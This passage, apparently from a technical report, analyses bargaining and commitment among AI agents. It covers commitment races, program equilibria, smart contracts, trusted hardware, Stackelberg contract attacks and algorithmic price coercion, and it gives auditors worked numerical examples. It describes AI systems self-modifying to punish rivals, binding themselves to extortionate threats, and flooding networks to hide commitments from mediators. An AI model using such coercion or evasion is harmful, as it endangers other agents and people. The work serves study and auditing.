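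So the result also depends on agents being willing to accept almost nothing. If both agents turn down anything under 30, as people often do, neither gains by demanding more than 70. Trying to commit is then dominant only when q is below 0.4.

### Odds that depend on the demand

In these calculations, an outrageous demand is as likely to hold as a reasonable one, and Dutta argues that much of the pessimism comes from this. If a party can back down by accepting a penalty, it weighs that penalty against what the other side is offering. The more A demands, the less B gets by conceding, so B is more likely to stick to its own demand. That gives A a reason to ask for less.

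In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Demanding everything is then never an equilibrium. The two sides always agree if they face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. But if the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, disagreement is again possible, even when both sides face the same cost.

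One of Dutta's examples is the dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, nobody knew which one the public would support. Hazare then drew enormous support and would have lost credibility with his supporters if he had retreated. The government had less to lose by retreating, and it backed down.

Software can produce either kind of cost. A program that nobody can alter makes backing down impossible, while a forfeited stake has a size that the other agent can weigh. An auditor should therefore estimate q separately for modest and extreme demands. In Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the parties' demands again determine how firmly they are bound. Parties who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although other equilibria involve delay.

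What happens when neither side turns out to be bound also matters. The running example assumes an even split in that case. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur points out that Crawford's model and Ellingsen and Miettinen's model also fix the division in advance. In Tatur's model, sides that aren't bound can settle somewhere between their two demands, so a demand can help the side that made it even when it doesn't bind. Wage talks often work this way. In 2015 the German union IG Metall asked for a 5.5 per cent raise, employers offered 2.2, and they settled on 3.4.

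Such opening demands don't drift far apart because, if they did, even agents free to compromise would do better to insist. Suppose A and B each demand 50 + h, their locks hold 10 per cent of the time, and neither can see whether the other's lock held. An agent whose lock fails can insist on its demand or meet halfway. If the other agent compromises whenever it is free, insisting gains h points 90 per cent of the time and loses 50 − h points the other 10 per cent, so compromising is better only if h is at most 5. The agents can therefore demand 55 each and still expect to settle, with a 1 per cent risk of conflict. Tatur proves that as commitments become weaker, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which here is 50/50.

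Chung and Wood (2019), in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, found that committing in turn can also prevent a clash. The side that goes first can make a threat moderate enough that the other side does better not to answer with its own. Suppose each lock holds 60 per cent of the time, and B sees A's attempt before choosing but doesn't yet know whether A's lock held. If A has asked for 67, B expects 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 50 = 39.8 if it makes no threat. B's most ambitious reply is to lock in 99, and even if that lock holds, B expects only 0.4 × 99 = 39.6. B therefore makes no threat, though it would if A had asked for 68.

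With more than two parties, whether bargaining is efficient depends largely on how many of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models parties that declare a minimum share before a vote, where each declaration binds with some probability. When the vote has to be unanimous, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and declarations are reliable enough. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient because proposers can leave out whoever has asked for too much.

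### Imitating a stubborn agent

An agent that can't bind itself might still gain by behaving as if it were bound. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which each party has a small chance of being a *stubborn type*, which always demands a particular share and accepts nothing less. A rational party can make the same demand and hope to pass for one. Abreu and Gul prove that if the parties can make offers often enough, a party that reveals itself to be flexible concedes almost at once. Neither wants to concede first, so each waits for the other to give in, which economists call a *war of attrition*.

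In lecture notes that share the original paper's title, *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) gives a short derivation of how fast the parties give in. Suppose A and B each demand 80 out of 100, and a deal loses 3 per cent of its value for each minute of delay. B can concede now and take 20. Waiting a minute loses B 3 per cent of that 20, or 0.6 points, but if A concedes during that minute, B gets 80 instead of 20, a gain of 60. B is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if A concedes with probability 0.6/60, or 1 per cent, in each minute. B would never give in if A conceded more often than that, and would give in immediately if A conceded less often.

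If A demands a points and B demands b, and B's payoff loses value at rate r_B, then A's rate of concession is

λ_A = r_B(100 − a) / (a + b − 100).

A's rate depends on B's impatience because it has to be just high enough to make waiting worthwhile for B.

Stubborn types never concede, so the longer A holds out, the more likely A is to be one. If A is stubborn with probability z at the start, a rational A will have conceded by time T_A = ln(1/z)/λ_A. With z = 0.1 and λ_A = 1 per cent a minute, that takes 230 minutes. Both agents must reach this point at the same time. If A reached it sooner, a rational B would concede immediately, and a rational A, expecting this, would not have conceded in the last few minutes before it.

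When A and B are identical, they do reach it together. They fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which has a probability of 1 per cent. But a rational agent expects only 20 points, because it is indifferent between waiting and giving in at the start. The loss from delay cancels out what it could gain by holding out.

If the agents differ, the one that would take longer to reach its time T is the weaker. It has to concede at the start with enough probability that both agents reach T at the same time. If B is the weaker, that probability is 1 − z_B × z_A^(−λ_B/λ_A).

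- **Impatience.** Suppose A loses 2 per cent a minute, B loses 4 per cent, both demand 80, and each is stubborn with probability 0.1. B gives in at the start 68 per cent of the time. A expects 61 points and B expects 20. If stubborn types are only a tenth as common, B gives in at once 90 per cent of the time and A expects 74.
- **Greed.** Suppose both lose 3 per cent a minute, but A demands 80 and B only 60. A is now the weaker, and gives in at the start 68 per cent of the time. A expects 40 and B expects 47. B does far better than the 20 it would have got by demanding 80 as well.

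An agent is also stronger if the other side thinks it more likely to be stubborn from the beginning.

Abreu and Gul find that if stubborn types make a wide enough variety of demands, delay disappears as the probability of stubbornness approaches zero. The parties' shares are then inversely proportional to their rates of impatience, so A would get about 67 points in the impatience example, and two equally patient agents would get 50 each. Even a slight chance of stubbornness can therefore determine the division, but it favours the more patient side rather than the one that demands the most.

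Real commitments that lapse can lead to the same kind of waiting. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and an uncommitted party can make a new one. The two sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the deal.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer suggested a split and a responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, nobody could commit. In another, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount, and in a third, both could commit simultaneously. The commitments never failed.

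When only the responder could commit, theory predicted a demand for 10 euros, which would leave the proposer with the 2 euros it could get anyway. Responders mostly committed to about half of the money or a little more. When both could commit, responders stayed even closer to half. Proposers also committed to half, although they could do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's demand. In late rounds, nearly every pair reached a deal in both versions with commitment, whereas many deals still failed without it. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results.

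This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about commitments that can easily fail. Two demands for 50 are also an equilibrium in the running example when locks never fail. The even split should break down when q is below one half, but the experiment did not test that case.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments. But responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew that the proposer had committed, so the risk of a clash didn't seem to restrain them. Neither experiment tests whether people imitate stubborn types, which Embrey and colleagues (2015), Fanning and Kloosterman (2022) and Heggedal and colleagues (2022) have studied in the laboratory.

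### The race to commit first

Abreu and Gul found that once both parties have chosen their demands, it hardly matters who can make offers or when. But the order in which they choose those demands can still affect the outcome. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is about what happens if each agent tries to commit before the other.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns *consequentialists*, meaning agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made out of malice, unless it has a reputation to protect. The first of two consequentialists to commit can therefore largely control what the other does. He adds that repeated dealings don't always prevent this.

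Who counts as "first" here depends more on what each agent knows than on when it acts. An agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it makes its own choice. In the running example with q = 0.9, if B expects A to look before committing, B can try to lock in 80 and count on A to hold back. If B knows that A will commit without looking, B does better by holding back. So A has a reason to commit without looking, and so does B. If both do, each expects 9.5 points.

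Thinking takes time, so the agents are also under pressure to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

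The two standards agree on 50/50 when A and B divide 100 points. But suppose that B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is still 50/50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the points in proportion to the most each side could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash one, they demand about 117 points between them, and each considers the other's demand unfair.

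Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in *acausal* bargaining, where agents that may never communicate predict each other's choices by reasoning about how the others think. An agent can't bluff there, because the others can in effect see its reasoning.

### Would capable agents race?

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* argues that even a clever agent might not foresee the disaster in time to choose a better commitment, because the race rewards agents for committing before they know enough to choose well. All of them would gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing early. An agent might have been naive when it made its commitment, even if it is wiser than a human by the time the commitment matters.

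The q = 0.5 case partly supports him. Even if both agents understand that game perfectly, both will try to commit, because trying is the dominant strategy. Intelligence doesn't help unless it gives them a new option. At q = 0.9, they may well understand that one of them should hold back, but they still need a way to decide which one.

Another objection appeals to *updateless* decision theories. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it learns what situation it is in, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. Such an agent might seem to have no need to hurry to commit. If B locks in 80, an updateless A can refuse to yield, provided that refusing was the best policy from the start. B can predict this, so B has less reason to lock in 80.

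Kokotajlo answers that going updateless is itself "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". It gives agents another reason to rush. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think about game theory before settling on a policy. Two updateless agents may also settle on incompatible policies. If both refuse anything under 50, they split the points evenly, but if both refuse anything under 80, they get nothing. Neither agent can tell which policy the other has chosen just by being updateless.

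Threats and costly fights are also fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect them among AI systems. An AI system might make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe than a person's. Some systems might be hard to retaliate against, or might care less about their reputations. And people do fight, especially where no authority can stop them. The argument about code is the strongest, but whoever runs the system may be able to stop it from changing its code.

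Finally, an agent that is persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" might be persuaded by so many other bad arguments of the same form that it could never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't rely on it. He is right not to, because hurrying to commit isn't always a mistake. In the running example with q = 0.9, if the other agent sees the commitment in time, the agent that commits expects 77 points and the one that waits expects 23.

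Kokotajlo labelled his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and he wasn't certain that the problem was big. He offered no formal model or experiment. The calculations above show that the incentive he describes exists under some conditions but depends heavily on them. Graded penalties for backing down weaken it, and so does a chance to commit in turn. It would also be weaker if A could lock in 80 only on condition that B had not locked in anything. But if B's lock carries the same condition, each agent's commitment depends on the other's, and someone has to work out what the two will do.

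## Making a commitment binding and conditional

A needs a device that checks whether B has locked in a demand and, only if B has not, holds A to demanding 80. People bind themselves with courts, deposits and reputations. Software agents can use all of these, and they can also publish the code that will make their decisions.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä sorts the ways advanced AI systems could make commitments into transparent designs, central arbitrators, networks of trust, automatic mechanisms, delegates and reputation. Ideally, a commitment device would express many kinds of commitment, work with the kinds of AI that people actually build, and cost less than the deals it makes possible are worth. Leskelä finds no option that clearly does all three.

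### Contracts, locked funds and trusted hardware

A legal contract binds because a court can penalize whoever breaks it, and the court and both parties can read it. But AI agents aren't legal entities, so Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose ways to link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that contracts also leave some cases uncovered and are expensive to enforce. If the 100 points were worth only a few dollars, A could break a contract with B and be fairly sure that B wouldn't sue.

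A hidden side agreement can also make a contract worthless. Suppose A stakes 60 points on refusing anything under 80, and the stake goes to agent C if A gives in. If C has privately agreed to return 55 points, A loses only 5 by giving in. When B holds out for 50, A will accept and keep 45. B can't discover the side agreement by reading the public contract. A contract that destroys the stake is safer because A has no recipient to make a private deal with.

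With escrow, A gives up control of the money before the deal begins, so B doesn't have to sue for it. A *smart contract* automates this. It is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that its author no longer controls after deploying it. Chan and colleagues describe how one agent could use such a contract to promise a payment, and the other could read the code before relying on it. Both escrow and smart contracts involve fees and tie up the money until the deal is settled. The main limitation of a smart contract is that it can act only on information it can access. It can detect that B has transferred 20 tokens, but it needs a trusted source of data to confirm that B has repaired a roof.

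A smart contract can also run exactly as written and still have results that hurt its users. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) mentions a $20 million loss caused by the exploitation of lopsided payoffs in a commitment. A smart contract also binds an account, not its owner. If A's account can't accept less than 80, A's owner can start a second agent with a new account and let it accept 50, so B has a reason to wait for the second agent. Linking agents to legal identities would help with this too, since B could check whether the commitment covers all the owner's agents.

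A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a processor. The machine's owner can't read or alter a program running inside it, and the hardware can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running, a process called remote attestation. A could put its rule for refusing offers in such an environment and send B the proof. Schlegel and Sun cite tests on NVIDIA's Hopper chips in which this protection slowed AI models by no more than 7 per cent. Another approach is to prove mathematically that a model ran as claimed. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that this took 10 to 20 times the normal running time for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

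Researchers have shown that attackers can extract secrets from trusted hardware by observing the timing of its operations or its use of memory. Even if the hardware is secure, attestation tells B only which program is running. That is enough if the program is a one-line rule such as "reject anything under 80", but if it is a large neural network, B still has to work out how it will respond.

Such hardware could also enforce the promise, mentioned by Hammond and colleagues, to erase information. A buyer of information usually wants to see it before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun suggest letting the buyer's agent read the information inside sealed hardware that deletes it unless the sale goes through. The seller still has to be sure that the agent can't keep a copy elsewhere.

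### Published code, delegates and verifiers

If A publishes its code, B can check how A will bargain. The code binds A only if A actually runs it and can't replace it, so A may also need trusted hardware or a blockchain. Leskelä doubts that systems built with current methods will be readable enough for this to work. Scientists still don't understand most of how the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* works, even though it has only 302 neurons and they have spent years trying to simulate it. Even if B understood all of A's code, A might have changed its surroundings before publishing the code, for instance by setting up another program to undo the deal.

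Publishing code also reveals trade secrets, which Sun and colleagues expect some agents won't accept. But Leskelä sees some reason for optimism, because very advanced systems might rebuild themselves in a form that others can read if being trusted earned them better deals.

A could instead hand the bargaining to a delegate with different aims. One of Leskelä's examples is a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market, whatever happens to profits. A rival considering entry should then expect a fight. The delegate's instructions can be short enough for B to audit even if A is opaque. But B also has to believe that A can't dismiss or overrule the delegate. Chan and colleagues point out that if the commitment exists only in the delegate's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), a user could escape it by shutting the delegate down.

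If neither agent can read the other, a third party might be able to read both. Leskelä imagines several AI systems jointly building an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, so that no single system can secretly bias it. The arbitrator's computing power would have to keep growing as theirs did, and nobody knows how large its lead would need to be. A less demanding option is for agents to vouch for one another. If agent D shares components with agent C and has a long history with agent E, it can help C and E trust each other. But verifiers can be dishonest. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator could take bribes to misreport what an agent is running, and that no single agent could prove it.

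An agent might also keep its word to protect its reputation. Relying on reputation requires little setup, but Leskelä notes that a patient agent has a reason to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it would do when they are high. A clean record from a thousand small deals is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would act in a very large one.

Many of these devices work only if the other side takes part in checking them. B will gladly examine A's promise to pay, but it has reason to ignore proof that A has bound itself to a threat to delete B's data. Leskelä therefore expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. She makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit threats but can't express complicated deals. Smart contracts may weaken her argument, because anyone can read most of them and B would struggle to prove that it hadn't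 read one.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments can be circular. If A and B will each lock in 80 only if the other doesn't, either could end up as the only one locked in, and their rules don't determine which. Some pairs of rules aren't consistent with any outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. They can't both keep that promise, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

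Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment instead of on the action that results from it. A shop's advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, did the same with computer programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use for that game, with Alice's first:

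| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alice defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so each gets 1. In a *program game*, they submit programs instead of choosing actions:

1. Alice and Bob each submit a program.
2. Each program receives the text of the other.
3. Each program outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for that pair of actions.

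Suppose both players submit Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice submits any other program, including one that always defects, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

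This works only if the texts match exactly. If Alice's programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect and each player gets 1, even though the blank line doesn't change how her program works. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by different AI systems. Each fund would rather they both support climate work than each clean up its own town. But each system might contain code specific to its fund's causes, so the texts would differ. Exact matching is more practical if a marketplace supplies a standard contract for both sides to sign.

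In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, rather than to how it is written. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another unless it hits the 1 per cent chance of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate.

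Bob can't exploit this. If his program cooperates with probability p, Alice's cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99p. Bob's expected payoff is then 1.03 + 1.97p, so he does best by always cooperating, which gets him 3. Always defecting gets him only 1.03 on average. Alice's program can respond only to how Bob's program behaves, so blank lines in his code no longer matter.

With a 1 per cent chance of stopping, a chain lasts 100 runs on average, which could take a lot of computation if each run uses a large neural network. Raising the chance to 10 per cent cuts the average to 10 runs. Bob would then get 1.3 by always defecting, still far less than the 3 he would get by cooperating. But Alice's program would cooperate with a defector 10 per cent of the time. It also always cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld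 discusses how to avoid this in the podcast interview AXRP's *49* (2026).

A program can also try to prove that its opponent will cooperate, but this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Simulating the opponent requires only that the program can run it and that the opponent can't tell the simulation from the real game. Otherwise, the opponent could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

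With three players, simple simulation can go on forever. Each program has to simulate two others, so if each run has a 1 per cent chance of stopping, it starts 1.98 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having every program read the same public sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They show that cooperation can then be an equilibrium with any number of players. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that exact matching can.

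### Fair and lopsided equilibria

Conditional commitments can support much more than mutual cooperation. Kalai and colleagues proved what they call the commitment folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of conditional commitment devices that either player is free to ignore. The equilibria of the game with these devices include every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions:

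- Some lottery over the game's outcomes produces those payoffs.
- Each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did everything possible to hold its payoff down.

One of their examples is a game in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without commitment, Alice and Bob both fight and get 2 each. If they can commit, they can hold a fair lottery over who relinquishes and average 5 each. They can also use a lottery that makes Bob relinquish 80 per cent of the time, which gives Alice an average of 8 and Bob 2.

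Kalai and colleagues' devices let the players run this lottery without an outside referee. Each player names three things: a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the lotteries match, the device adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. In the 80 per cent lottery, Bob relinquishes if the result is below 0.8, and otherwise Alice does. For example, if Alice names 0.7 and Bob names 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Bob relinquishes and Alice gets 10. If either player picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result. If the lotteries don't match, both players use their fallback action, which here is to fight.

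In the 8–2 equilibrium, Alice takes the whole gain from the agreement. Bob gets the 2 he would have got by fighting, so he gains nothing by naming a different lottery. The same device supports both this split and 5–5. The running example also has equal and unequal equilibria (the figures are again illustrations). It is an equilibrium for both agents to submit a program that gives each 50 points if the texts match and demands all 100 otherwise. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit the same program with 99 points for A and 1 for B, because B would get nothing by submitting anything else. An auditor who knows that two agents can make conditional commitments can therefore infer that they could reach an efficient deal, but very little about how they would divide it.

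The theorem shows what is possible, but Kalai and colleagues warn that their commitment devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* covers agents that can also conditionally disclose private information.

### Who writes the first contract

In a program game, neither player sees the other's program before submitting its own. But contracts on a blockchain usually arrive one after another, and an early contract can include a response to every contract that might follow. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach showed in *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) that when only one player can deploy a contract, that player is in the position of a Stackelberg leader. If both players can deploy contracts, one after the other, the result is a *reverse Stackelberg game*, in which the leader commits to a response to each strategy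 the follower might choose.

The order in which players deploy their contracts can reverse who benefits. Suppose B proposes a split of 100 points and A accepts or rejects it. Without contracts, B offers A 1 point and A accepts. If A deploys the first contract, it can commit to rejecting every offer below 99, and B can't get more than 1 point with a later contract. If B deploys first, it can commit to never offering more than 1 point, and A's later contract can't improve on that.

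The leader gains even more if its contract can read the later one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Alice gets nothing from an unconditional commitment, because Bob defects whatever she locks in, and she gets at most 1. Now let Alice write the first contract and make it depend on Bob's:

- If Bob's contract makes him cooperate for certain, Alice cooperates with probability 0.34.
- Otherwise, Alice defects.

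Bob expects 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 if he complies and at most 1 if he doesn't, so he complies. Alice expects 3 × 0.34 + 4 × 0.66 = 3.66. She takes nearly all of the gain from cooperation, leaving Bob only 0.02 better off than if both had defected. If Bob had written first, he would have got 3.66.

Sun and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents trained by trial and error similarly learned to propose contracts that left the other side almost nothing. They expect agents in real deployments to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding a network so that a mediator doesn't see other agents' commitments. On a blockchain, whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their order, and can also see the contracts first and insert its own before or after them.

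In some games, the equilibrium payoffs stay the same even when every agent can deploy a contract, in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call these games *Stackelberg resilient*. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every agent's favourite outcome. In one game that they show isn't resilient, an agent gets the other's coin by binding itself to trigger nuclear annihilation unless the other hands it over, much like A's threat to delete B's data.

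Landis and Schwartzbach mainly test two escrow mechanisms for selling an item to a buyer who might falsely complain. In one, the buyer and seller both leave deposits, and the escrow contract checks a digital fingerprint of the item if the buyer disputes delivery. Suppose, for illustration, that the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 40. But the seller can deploy its own contract that sends the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery. The buyer complies because it still gains 20 after losing its deposit, compared with 0 from a refund. The seller gains nothing from this, so the attack relies on their assumption that agents are slightly malicious.

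The other mechanism is Stackelberg resilient. It uses an outside judge, who is sometimes wrong, to settle any dispute the seller contests. A seller that forced a false dispute would risk having the judge side with the buyer, so it no longer has a reason to force one.

Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of agents can deploy contracts stays resilient when fewer can. An auditor who establishes resilience for all the agents therefore needn't check smaller groups. Checking only one contract at a time isn't enough, because the flawed escrow mechanism passes that test and fails only when the buyer and seller can both deploy contracts. A computer can check resilience quickly for two agents who can see every earlier move, but with more than two agents the problem is NP-hard even for a single contract.

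### Choosing when to commit and what to see

All of these models fix in advance the order in which agents commit and what each agent knows when it commits. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lets the agents choose both. It divides their interaction at a time T, when each agent first knows the single program that the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it said it would do, such as walking away or starting a conflict.

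DiGiovanni's example program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. If it can't, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. In the running example, it would take all 100 points from a program that accepts anything. Two copies would settle on 50 each, because neither could prove that the other would accept 0 points. It would reach no deal with a program that insisted on 70.

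Before T, an agent can commit to some constraints on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking or developing new abilities. The constraints can be partial. For example, A could commit early to never accepting less than 50 and decide everything else when it knows more. It could also hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or its developers could put a norm of impartial bargaining into a public document that governs how the AI behaves.

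Partial commitments reduce the pressure that Kokotajlo described, because an agent can protect itself early without settling its whole policy while it still knows little. They don't remove that pressure, because early commitments can still conflict. If A has ruled out accepting less than 50 and B has ruled out accepting less than 60, no deal is possible, however much either learns afterwards.

Closing the channel through which it would learn of another agent's commitment can protect an agent while it prepares its own. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program that would propose an even split, but can't yet bind itself to it. B might lock in 80 in the meantime, which helps B only if A finds out and yields. If A shows B that it has closed the channel, B has less reason to try. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because B might do the same. Both agents would then commit without seeing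 what the other had done, which left them with 9.5 points each in the earlier example where locks held 90 per cent of the time.

The model makes strong assumptions. It includes only two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information, and it leaves out the choices of the AI systems' developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change which remedies look most promising. That may be so, but they can change how often agents clash and how much they lose. An auditor also has to establish that the commitments are credible, which is difficult with most of the devices above.

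Unlike the theory of program games, the model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. That theory doesn't explain how two agents would choose programs that fit together. Suppose A submits the program that divides the points 50/50 if the texts match, and B submits the one that gives B 80. Each program would be part of an equilibrium if both agents had submitted it. But because the texts don't match, each program demands all 100 points, and the agents get nothing.

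Ordinary talk can help parties settle on the same contract. Kalai and colleagues describe a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to choose the same contract if they can't communicate, but quite likely to if they can discuss it first.

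## Finding where greater capability becomes a larger share

In most of the calculations so far, A and B have had the same abilities. Suppose now that A is more capable. It gets more than 50 points only if its greater ability changes what B finds it best to do.

That could happen in six ways. A might commit earlier than B, bind itself more reliably, predict B's reservation value, compute better commitments, check B's commitments, or avoid exposure to them. An auditor should look at each one separately, since an agent can be well ahead in one and behind in another. (The numbers worked out on A and B, and on two made-up firms, are again illustrations.)

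### Committing earlier and reacting faster

Locking in 80 first helps A only if B learns of the lock before making its own choice. Suppose A locks at 9:00 and B locks at 9:05, but B doesn't learn of A's lock until 9:10. A's lock then has no influence on B's choice, and both end up with nothing. An auditor should therefore record when each agent made its commitment and when the other agent could first see it.

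Speed can also help an agent to go second. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that differ in how often they can change their prices, or in whether they can commit to a rule that reacts to a rival's price. With either difference, prices end up between those the firms would set simultaneously and those they would set in turn. If a higher price from one firm makes it worthwhile for the other to charge more, as is typical, the faster firm charges less than the slower one and earns more, because it can always be the one that replies. In the earlier price example, the firm that set its price first earned 32.14, and the firm that saw that price and replied earned 33.15.

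A firm gains much more from speed when it can also commit. Brown and MacKay, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm whose algorithm updates prices faster than its rival does and sticks to one pricing rule for many periods. This firm can push prices above the competitive level by itself, even if its rival looks only at current profits and couldn't sustain a cartel.

As before, each of the two firms sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they colluded, both would charge 6 and earn 36. Suppose instead that firm A's algorithm charges 6 as long as B charges 7.50, and drops its price to 0 as soon as B charges anything else. B can earn at most 18 by disobeying, at a price of 3, but earns 22.50 by obeying, so it obeys. A then earns 45, more than under collusion, and B's customers also pay more.

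In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm can earn more than it would by colluding, and consumers can be worse off than under full collusion. In their simulations, a rival that used a learning rule to set its prices soon ended up at the coerced outcome because it learned to respond well to A's rule.

An auditor could find A's threat to drop its price to 0 by reading its code. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can rise above the competitive level even if neither seller's algorithm contains an explicit threat and both sellers maximise their own revenue. Deploying an algorithm is itself a commitment if the other seller chooses its algorithm afterwards. So besides searching the code for threats, an auditor needs to know who deployed first and how long each agent must keep its rule before it can revise it.

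### Binding oneself more reliably

Suppose A's attempts to commit succeed with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.3. As before, each agent can try to lock in a demand for 80 without seeing what the other has done. The expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 50, 50 | 41, 59 |
| **A tries** | 77, 23 | 54.5, 18.5 |

A does better by trying, whatever B does. B can work this out, so it expects A to try. B then gets 23 points by holding back and 18.5 by trying, so it holds back. Since only A tries, there is no conflict, and the expected shares are 77 for A and 23 for B.

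Much of A's gain comes from deterring B. If both agents succeed only 30 per cent of the time, both try to commit, and each expects 45.5. Raising A's success rate to just under 60 per cent increases its expected payoff only to 50, because B still tries. Once A's rate passes 60 per cent, B stops trying and A's expected payoff jumps to 68, while B expects about 32 on either side of the threshold. A small improvement in A's reliability can therefore raise its payoff by about 18 points if it crosses the threshold, but by almost nothing otherwise.

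Deterrence fails if B gets nothing by yielding. Suppose the only demand either agent can lock in is for everything. B expects 5 points if it holds back and 6.5 if it tries to lock in its demand, so it tries. A then expects 66.5 points, and 27 per cent of cases end in conflict. B's attempt raises its own expected score by 1.5 points and lowers A's by 28.5.

A can avoid this by asking for a little less, provided that B sees the demand before deciding whether to try. If A tries to lock in 94, B expects 10.4 points by holding back and at most about 10.3 by trying, even if B demands everything. So B holds back, and A expects 89.6. Leaving B 6 points raises A's expected score by about 23 points. An agent that can bind itself reliably but doesn't see why moderation helps would miss this gain.

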